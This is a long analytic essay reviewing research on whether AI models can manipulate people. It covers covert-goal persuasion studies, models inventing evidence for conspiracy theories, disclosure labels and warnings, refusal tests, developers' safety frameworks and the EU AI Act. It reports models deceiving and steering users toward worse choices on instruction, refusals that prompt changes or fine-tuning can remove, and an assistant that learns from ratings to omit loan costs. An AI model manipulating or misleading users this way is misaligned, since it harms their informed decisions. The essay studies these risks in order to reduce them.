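Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more personal decisions in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal. For half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt and false urgency, while for the other half they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

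The decisions covered three subjects:

- **Public policy.** Participants rated a national policy. They could then sign a petition and give up some of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a further £1 bonus on the strategy they had chosen.
- **Health.** They chose between two invented supplements, typically a fast one with possible side effects and a slower, gentler one. They could then ask to see a health adviser, and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

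The model argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants who began on the other side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who began neutral or on the model's side counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
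|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
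| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance. Its effects on actions were smaller. More people signed petitions and staked their bonus with the model than with the cards, but the differences in donations, requests for advisers and supplement trials could all be due to chance.

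It isn't obvious that any of these choices harmed anyone, even on paper. Each fund and each supplement had advantages, so a participant who switched hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The staked pound would supposedly double if the chosen strategy did well in a simulated market, halve if it did badly, and otherwise stay the same. On average, staking it pays whenever

£1.00 × chance of doubling > £0.50 × chance of halving,

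which holds as long as doubling is more than half as likely as halving. The extra ten people in a hundred who staked their pound after talking to the manipulative model may therefore have made the better choice. They also staked it on their own final strategy, which wasn't always the one the model had recommended.

The supplement trial comes closest to testing whether a model can get people to spend money on something dubious, and the model made almost no difference there. The experiments show that a model with a hidden goal can sway people on questions about their own money, but they don't show that it can get people to choose something plainly bad for them.

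### More manipulation, little more effect

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. On all four policy outcomes, the two versions were within about 4 points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If the cues were what persuaded people, the version instructed to use them should have done much better.

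Results were mixed in the other subjects. The model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views on finance and did better on both belief measures in health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether cues caused these differences. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than their use of cues, since only one prohibited deception.

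The researchers also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue had a significant link with behaviour. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt-tripping makes people less likely to change their beliefs.

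The counts are rough. The model that labelled the replies agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set, and people also disagreed with one another on that set. Random labelling errors would make the connection between cues and persuasion look weaker than it is, but they are very unlikely to have produced the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%.

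A test of propensity is still useful because, according to the researchers, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. In conversations with simulated users, the model used manipulative cues in 1.9% of its replies when its task was to help the user decide. This rose to 22.3% when it was given a side to argue for, even without being told to manipulate. But halving the number of cues would not necessarily make the model half as persuasive, and a model that used very few might still influence people strongly. Participants were poor at spotting the bias. They gave the model that secretly argued for one side of a policy an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective.

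### Differences between subjects and countries

In Google DeepMind's summary, King reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health. That result depends heavily on the comparison with the cards. The health cards contained reviews that supposedly came from a focus group, and 58% of their readers strengthened their view. Only 17% did after reading the finance cards, which summarised analysts' opinions. Among only the people who talked to the manipulative model, views strengthened most often in health (59%) and least often in finance (49%), which reverses the ranking.

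Ranking the subjects by how often participants changed sides gives yet another order, with finance at 65%, health at 55% and policy at 49%. The scales measured different things, so none of these rankings deserves much weight. Akbulut and colleagues say the cards may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that safety training made the model stiff on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. They advise testing a model on each subject where people will rely on it, which applies whichever subject comes out worst.

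Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and policy, for example, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to sign up for something or pay. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, they could reflect general differences between countries in how people use rating scales or respond to offers. They don't establish that AI manipulation works better in one country than another.

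### Decisions with a wrong answer

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each considered three situations on behalf of an imaginary person. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and the rest chose how to handle emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

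One of the harmful purchases looked like a scam, as it had a low price and few reviews and could only be pre-ordered. Another cost more than the person's budget. The third had a low starting price but required a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget. For the emotional troubles, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent about it or blame oneself.

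Participants rated the four options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions awarded 100 points for the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

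| Change in decision | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the effect size that the researchers report matches the figures here.)

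The list of tactics did not change how many people chose badly, though it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people choosing purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version without. This fits the Google DeepMind result that more manipulative language is not necessarily more persuasive. A model with a bad goal can apparently cause most of the harm by recommending the wrong thing in a helpful tone. Most participants called even the manipulative versions helpful.

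The sample was small, with about 39 people in each group. The researchers also analysed the 699 decisions as though each came from a different person, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The main result still holds. Even if each person's three decisions carried no more information than one, the 33-point gap for purchases would be about three standard errors, too large to put down to chance.

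The hypothetical choices are a more serious weakness. Participants had no money at stake and were choosing for somebody else, so they had little reason to resist. The products had no brand names, and participants could not look up reviews. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate. The experiment is good evidence that people who have only an assistant's advice to rely on will often accept a bad recommendation, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with their own savings.

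### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Researchers can use conspiracy theories to test whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the US government was behind the 11 September 2001 attacks. A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false, so when the model raised belief in a theory, it nearly always made people's beliefs less accurate.

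Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. These are the average changes:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

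The models that could lie raised belief in the theories about as much as they lowered it. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions. In an earlier experiment with 1,192 people, deceptive explanations of news headlines persuaded people more than honest ones did (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024).

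The three newer models in the table raised belief by about 20 points on average, compared with 12 for standard GPT-4o. They also wrote about twice as much. The larger increase in belief fits the view that newer models are more persuasive, but the newer models' results come from a later experiment with different participants, so the comparison is loose.

Arguing for the truth had some advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Most of the participants the model misled came to think the theory might have some truth to it, and few became convinced.

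All the participants started out undecided, with a belief between 25 and 75, so the results don't show that a model could change the mind of someone who is sure the moon landings happened. They apply to many of the questions people ask an assistant, since people often ask because they don't know the answer.

People with more general trust in AI also moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. This fits poorly with the argument about trusted assistants, in which trust and use grow together. Perhaps frequent users have seen AI make more mistakes. But these are correlations across different people, none of whom had months of experience with the model that misled them.

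### Corrections

After the conversation, the participants whom the model had tried to convince of a theory learned that it might have given them false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

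So the false beliefs could be corrected, at least when they were a few minutes old. The conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and included an admission that the first model had misled them. Users misled by an assistant normally get none of this. To correct them, someone would have to know what the assistant had said and reach them before they acted.

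### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model remained about as good at arguing against the theories.

This happened in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it had set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, it did argue for the theory, but kept only 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

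(0.852 × 7.6) + (0.148 × −14.4) ≈ 4.3,

which is close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured. They attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. By this arithmetic, slightly more than half of it came from the model having a weaker case when it couldn't invent evidence.

A 7.6-point increase in belief is still considerable for a model instructed to tell the truth. Only 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction. It misled people mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Without the instruction, the conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by more than 10 points.

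The forum post about the politician and the adviser suggested that an AI system could mislead people without lying, but it offered little evidence, and these results provide some. Checking each statement for accuracy would not have caught selected truths being used to mislead. But selected truths worked less well than made-up claims, which suggests a limit to this method.

### What people would write to share

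In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a large advantage here. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would post for it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

Arguing for the theory changed what people would post much less than arguing against it. Claude and Grok each raised the share of people who would post in its favour by almost 9 percentage points, and Gemini raised it by 4, but all three increases could be due to chance. Yet these models had changed private beliefs by similar amounts whether they argued for the theory or against it. Among the conversations in which models followed their instructions, arguing against theories shifted the posts about three times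 as much as arguing for them.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, beliefs that a model has planted may spread less easily than corrections do. The posts were imaginary, though, because the researchers didn't want to put conspiracy theories online. Concern for reputation also doesn't protect people making private decisions, such as the woman with the loan, who can sign the contract without telling anyone what she believes about it.

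### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. An experiment to test this needs participants who lose something by giving in, and trained human persuaders to compare with the AI. The experiments by Akbulut, Sabour and Costello and their co-authors had no human persuaders. The contest in which Claude beat professional canvassers had trained human persuaders, but it asked people for a small gift to charity.

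The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* comes closer. Quiz takers lost money when they answered wrongly, yet Claude led them to the wrong answer more often than human persuaders did. However, those persuaders had no training, and the quiz takers thought the wrong answer was right, so they didn't know they were acting against their interest.

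In romance-baiting scams, a criminal spends weeks building a relationship online before proposing a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which participants chatted with a human operator and with an AI system posing as a human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% carried out a task it set them, compared with 18% for the human. This is worrying because these scams depend on trust, but doing a task for someone in a study is very different from sending them one's savings.

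Other results with real money give the sceptics some support. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Talking it over with ChatGPT or another person didn't change what they decided. Both were giving advice rather than trying to persuade, so the result shows only that ordinary advice doesn't always change a financial decision.

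In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the assistant strongly affected which book people chose. But the people it persuaded were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so by their own valuation, it hadn't made them noticeably worse off.

Whether the prediction looks right depends on what acting against one's interest means. If it means knowingly accepting a loss, nobody has shown that AI can get people to do this on any scale, let alone better than a trained human can. If it includes being misled about where one's interest lies, which is how most fraud works, the prediction looks doubtful. AI has beaten untrained people at misleading others in the quiz, and it has beaten trained people at persuasion when the listener has little or nothing to lose. AI would probably also beat trained people at misleading others, but researchers haven't tested this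 yet.

Researchers could use small sums to test safely whether AI can persuade people to make choices that harm them. Participants would receive £20 and choose between two savings offers, one of which would leave them £5 worse off. Experienced salespeople or an AI model would argue for the worse offer, and the researchers would refund any losses afterwards. If 35% of people chose it after talking to a salesperson and 45% after talking to the AI, the study would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more people if each salesperson spoke to many of them. Half of the participants would see the final totals beside the two offers. If the AI persuaded many people only when the totals were missing, self-interest would be protecting people who could see which offer was better for them.

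## Whether safeguards reduce the risk

A safeguard that protects people from an outsider who misuses an assistant may not protect them from the assistant itself or the company that configured it. The woman with the car loan would benefit from a notice that her assistant's deployer earns commission on five-year loans, but that deployer designs the screen where the notice would appear.

### Labels and disclosures

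Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Labels that disclose this seem to have little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

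Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But such judgements are weak evidence of how much the arguments changed anyone's mind.

A label can add even less with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the Levers study. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the on-screen notice varied.

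| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. People already knew they were talking to an AI, even without the notice, and at least 98% of participants in every group said so. Of those who saw no notice, 30% wrongly remembered seeing one.

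The fuller notice named the position that the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had orders to hide its aim. This gave participants reason to treat the chatbot's arguments as weaker evidence, because a speaker ordered to argue for a policy would find some good points whether or not the policy was good. Participants who saw the fuller notice also reported arguing back more in their heads. But they reported this after giving their final opinion, so the experiment can't establish that arguing back protected them.

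The experiment also can't show which part of the notice mattered. People may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot was hiding something, in which case a plain statement of its aim would protect them less. The notice was also new to them, and someone who sees it every day for a year will probably stop reading it.

### When the deployer is dishonest

The notice was accurate because the same researchers wrote both the notice and the chatbot's instructions. A lender that steers its customers has no reason to be so frank, and could even claim that its assistant has no commercial aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they chose the recipients.

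An auditor who can read the system prompt could catch a lender that lies about the instructions it gave its assistant, but might not find a bias that came from training. If the assistant had learned from users' ratings to leave out loan totals, its system prompt might still contain only an instruction to give helpful advice, and the lender could disclose that instruction honestly without revealing the bias.

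A school, a bank or a browser could give people a general warning, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the deployer. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that takes less than a minute to read. It explains that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that argued about housing or another political subject, usually against their own view. Warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference.

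"About half" is probably too precise. The researchers also averaged the effect in points and found that the warning reduced the average change by 2.1 points, from 8.4 without a warning, or about a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently. However, people who start with strong views tend to give milder answers the second time anyway, so some of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion. The warning may therefore have removed a larger share of the real effect than either estimate. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

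People also read the warning just before a conversation in which it was true. A warning on every assistant would mostly appear beside honest answers. Imagine that 1,000 people ask about a loan, that 990 get a good answer and 10 a slanted one, and that any answer changes the choice of one person in five. Then

good answers: 990 × 0.2 = 198 better choices

slanted answers: 10 × 0.2 = 2 worse choices.

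A warning that halved the influence of every answer would prevent one worse choice and 99 better ones. A warning is only worth having if it makes people more suspicious of slanted answers than of good ones. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in AI in general, which hints that it might be that selective. But their study had no group that received honest advice, and they name whether it is selective as a question for later work.

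### Why warnings help less with shopping

In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, one group saw "Sponsored" labels and also read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books. This is fairly close to disclosing its aim. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who had neither the labels nor the warning. The margin of error on this difference is about 7 points, so the true reduction could be as large as 12.5 points. Measured against the 41.2 points by which the unlabelled chatbot beat chance, that is

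12.5 ÷ 41.2 ≈ 30%,

well short of the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The comparison is slightly loose, because the two groups took part about three weeks apart.

People who knew about the promotion may have had little reason to resist it, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others. But warnings also failed with the slanted writing assistants, which, like the chatbot, controlled what the user considered. Being sceptical can help people think of objections to a political argument, but not of books the chatbot never showed them. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere.

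The chatbot's methods fit this explanation. It praised nearly every sponsored book, but its success was more closely associated with how it described the others, either with caveats or in a flat sentence or two. A warning about the five-year loan would help the woman most if it told her to ask for the total cost of each offer.

Hiding the promotion made the chatbot less persuasive. When it was instructed to be subtle, only 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, because it criticized the alternatives less. A deployer that hides promotion for fear of exposure therefore loses some influence, even if nobody is checking. People who learned about the promotion afterwards also thought slightly less of their choice, and about 5% of them switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar.

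### Models that refuse to persuade

Another safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse requests to persuade people of harmful things. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures how well this works with the test described earlier, which counts a model's attempts to persuade a simulated user. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 600 topics, from cake and pie to kidnapping for ransom. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on newer models. The table covers only topics that almost everyone would agree are harmful, such as terrorism and human trafficking.

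| Model | Developer | How often it tried to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 test) | OpenAI | 60 to 90%, depending on the topic |
| Claude 4 Opus (2025 test) | Anthropic | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 test) | Google | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 (2026 test) | OpenAI | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2026 test) | Anthropic | near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2026 test) | Google | almost always |

OpenAI and Anthropic evidently found a way to make their models refuse, but Google's results have been erratic. After the researchers reported the problem in 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 that was more than 50 percentage points less willing to try to persuade than earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro then lost that improvement. It still tried to persuade 75% of the time when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, including one that described the exchange as a research study. Making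 it reason for longer before answering cut the rate from about 90% to about 25%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash was much less willing to try than Gemini 3 Pro.

The test is relevant to dishonest deployers because it puts the request to persuade in the system prompt, where a deployer would put it. Refusals give some protection against a deployer who openly asks for something egregiously harmful. That protection is weaker if the deployer can also retrain the model. After a small amount of extra training on harmful examples, GPT-4o almost never refused.

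Most steering wouldn't trigger a refusal because it resembles ordinary work, such as selling a five-year loan or recommending books in a shop. Even when asked to argue for conspiracy theories, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so at least 80% of the time. Salvi and colleagues ran their shopping experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, a slightly later model than the one Kowal and colleagues tested. They found no significant differences between the models in how many people they steered to a sponsored book, even though Claude and Gemini had responded about as differently as possible on terrorism and trafficking.

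A gradual tilt is even harder to refuse, because no single message has to contain anything objectionable. Suppose an unbiased assistant leaves out the total cost in 10% of its answers about loans, for brevity, and a tilted one leaves it out in 14%. No single omission would prove the tilt, and an auditor would need about 1,000 answers from each assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also need a baseline. One option is to compare answers about loans that pay commission with answers about similar loans that don't. This comparison would miss a tilt that came from users' ratings, because it would affect both kinds of loan equally.

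A more obedient model can also be easier to misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more faithfully than earlier versions, and that this has made it more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. With such prompts, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of test scenarios, up from 16% for Grok 4. Most customers want an assistant that does what its deployer says, so developers face commercial pressure to make models more obedient.

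### Developers' own thresholds

Developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add protections once a model reaches a certain level. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each treat manipulation differently.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only one of the three companies' frameworks to set a threshold for manipulation. The threshold, the exploratory level mentioned earlier, covers manipulative abilities that could do severe harm in high-stakes settings. If a model reached it, Google would have to show that safeguards such as monitoring and closing accounts had reduced the risk enough for release. Google can also consider whether competitors have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add less to the danger. This is reasonable for one company, but if all of them did it, each could use the others'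 weaker safeguards to justify releasing its own model.

The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm. It has a separate category for models that might undermine human control, but that category has no threshold for manipulation. The framework also considers misuse by Google's own staff and concludes that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough. But a bias that arose in training would not count as misuse, and background checks would not catch a bias that the company chose for business reasons.

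OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework covers only harm that is sudden or irreversible and on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and by investigating influence operations.

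OpenAI is probably right that slow persuasion doesn't fit that definition, but this means the definition excludes the kind of influence a trusted assistant would have, which builds up over months. Rules about how customers may use a product also do little about faults in the product itself. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew didn't involve customers breaking the terms of use.

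In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said that the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The company relies more on the model's character. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to manipulate people, and doesn't let deployers override this when manipulation would go against users' interests. Of the three approaches, this one most directly addresses the risk of a dishonest deployer. Whether it works depends on what Claude counts as manipulation, and Claude Opus 4.5 steered shoppers when the researchers asked it to.

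### What the published tests measure

The thresholds are only as good as the tests behind them, and some of those tests are poor. xAI measured manipulation by having Grok 4.20 play MakeMeSay against a small version of Grok 3 rather than a person. In this game, one model has 15 turns to get the other to say a secret word, and must not say the word first. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

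The game evidently doesn't measure the kind of persuasion that matters, so its uniformly low scores offer little reassurance. Grok 4 raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 points in Costello and colleagues' experiments, and Grok 4.20 was among the newest models in the study in which AI models beat champion debaters.

Google's tests are much better because they use human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), as Kowal and colleagues describe it, found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. However, the odds of changing someone's belief were on average about twice as high as with Gemini 2.5, and the margins of error were so wide that the test could hardly have shown a significant difference. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro probably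 is more effective. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show that the risk stayed the same either. A company that wants to say a new model is no more manipulative than the last one should recruit enough people to detect a difference that would worry it.

King notes that Google's published manipulation study measures what a model can do but doesn't test the safeguards on its output. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its framework's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a brief summary of the results. An outsider can't judge from a summary whether a test was large enough to find anything.

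### The law and an assistant that nobody meant to bias

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and since August 2025 regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover for breaches. If the woman lived in an EU country and her assistant left out the totals only because users had rewarded reassuring replies, the ban would cover her case only if all of its conditions were met.

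| Condition | The loan reply |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because nobody chose the omission |
| The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Probably met, since an effect is enough |
| The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for one borrower |
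| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful for £1,020 over five years |

The word "purposefully" may not defeat the case, because the European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards them, without anyone intending it. A developer that had taken sensible precautions would still have a good defence. The larger difficulty is proof, since the woman can't show what she would have done after a better answer. The developer could give a random half of its users the totals and estimate how many would have chosen differently, but it has little reason to do so if it suspects the result would be unfavourable.

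Article 5 also forbids systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and this part doesn't mention purpose. It might cover an assistant that learned to push long loans on people in debt, though it's less clear whether it would cover one that learned to single out lonely people.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the largest models must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Signing is voluntary, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk that it dropped from its own framework. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful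 decision-makers. That covers the politician whose assistant turns him against his adviser, but only if someone planned it. An accidental tilt reaches a large population without being strategic, so a developer could comply with the Code in good faith and never look for one. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there has been little time for decisions that would clarify such points.

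Older consumer law protects the woman better. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid businesses to leave out information that customers need for a decision, and a business can break these rules without intent or significant harm. Consumer credit law in the EU and Britain also requires lenders to state the total amount payable before she signs. If she asked both lenders for their terms in writing and read them, she would see the two totals whatever the assistant had left out. No law requires a similar document for someone deciding whether to trust a colleague, leave a husband or stop taking a medicine.
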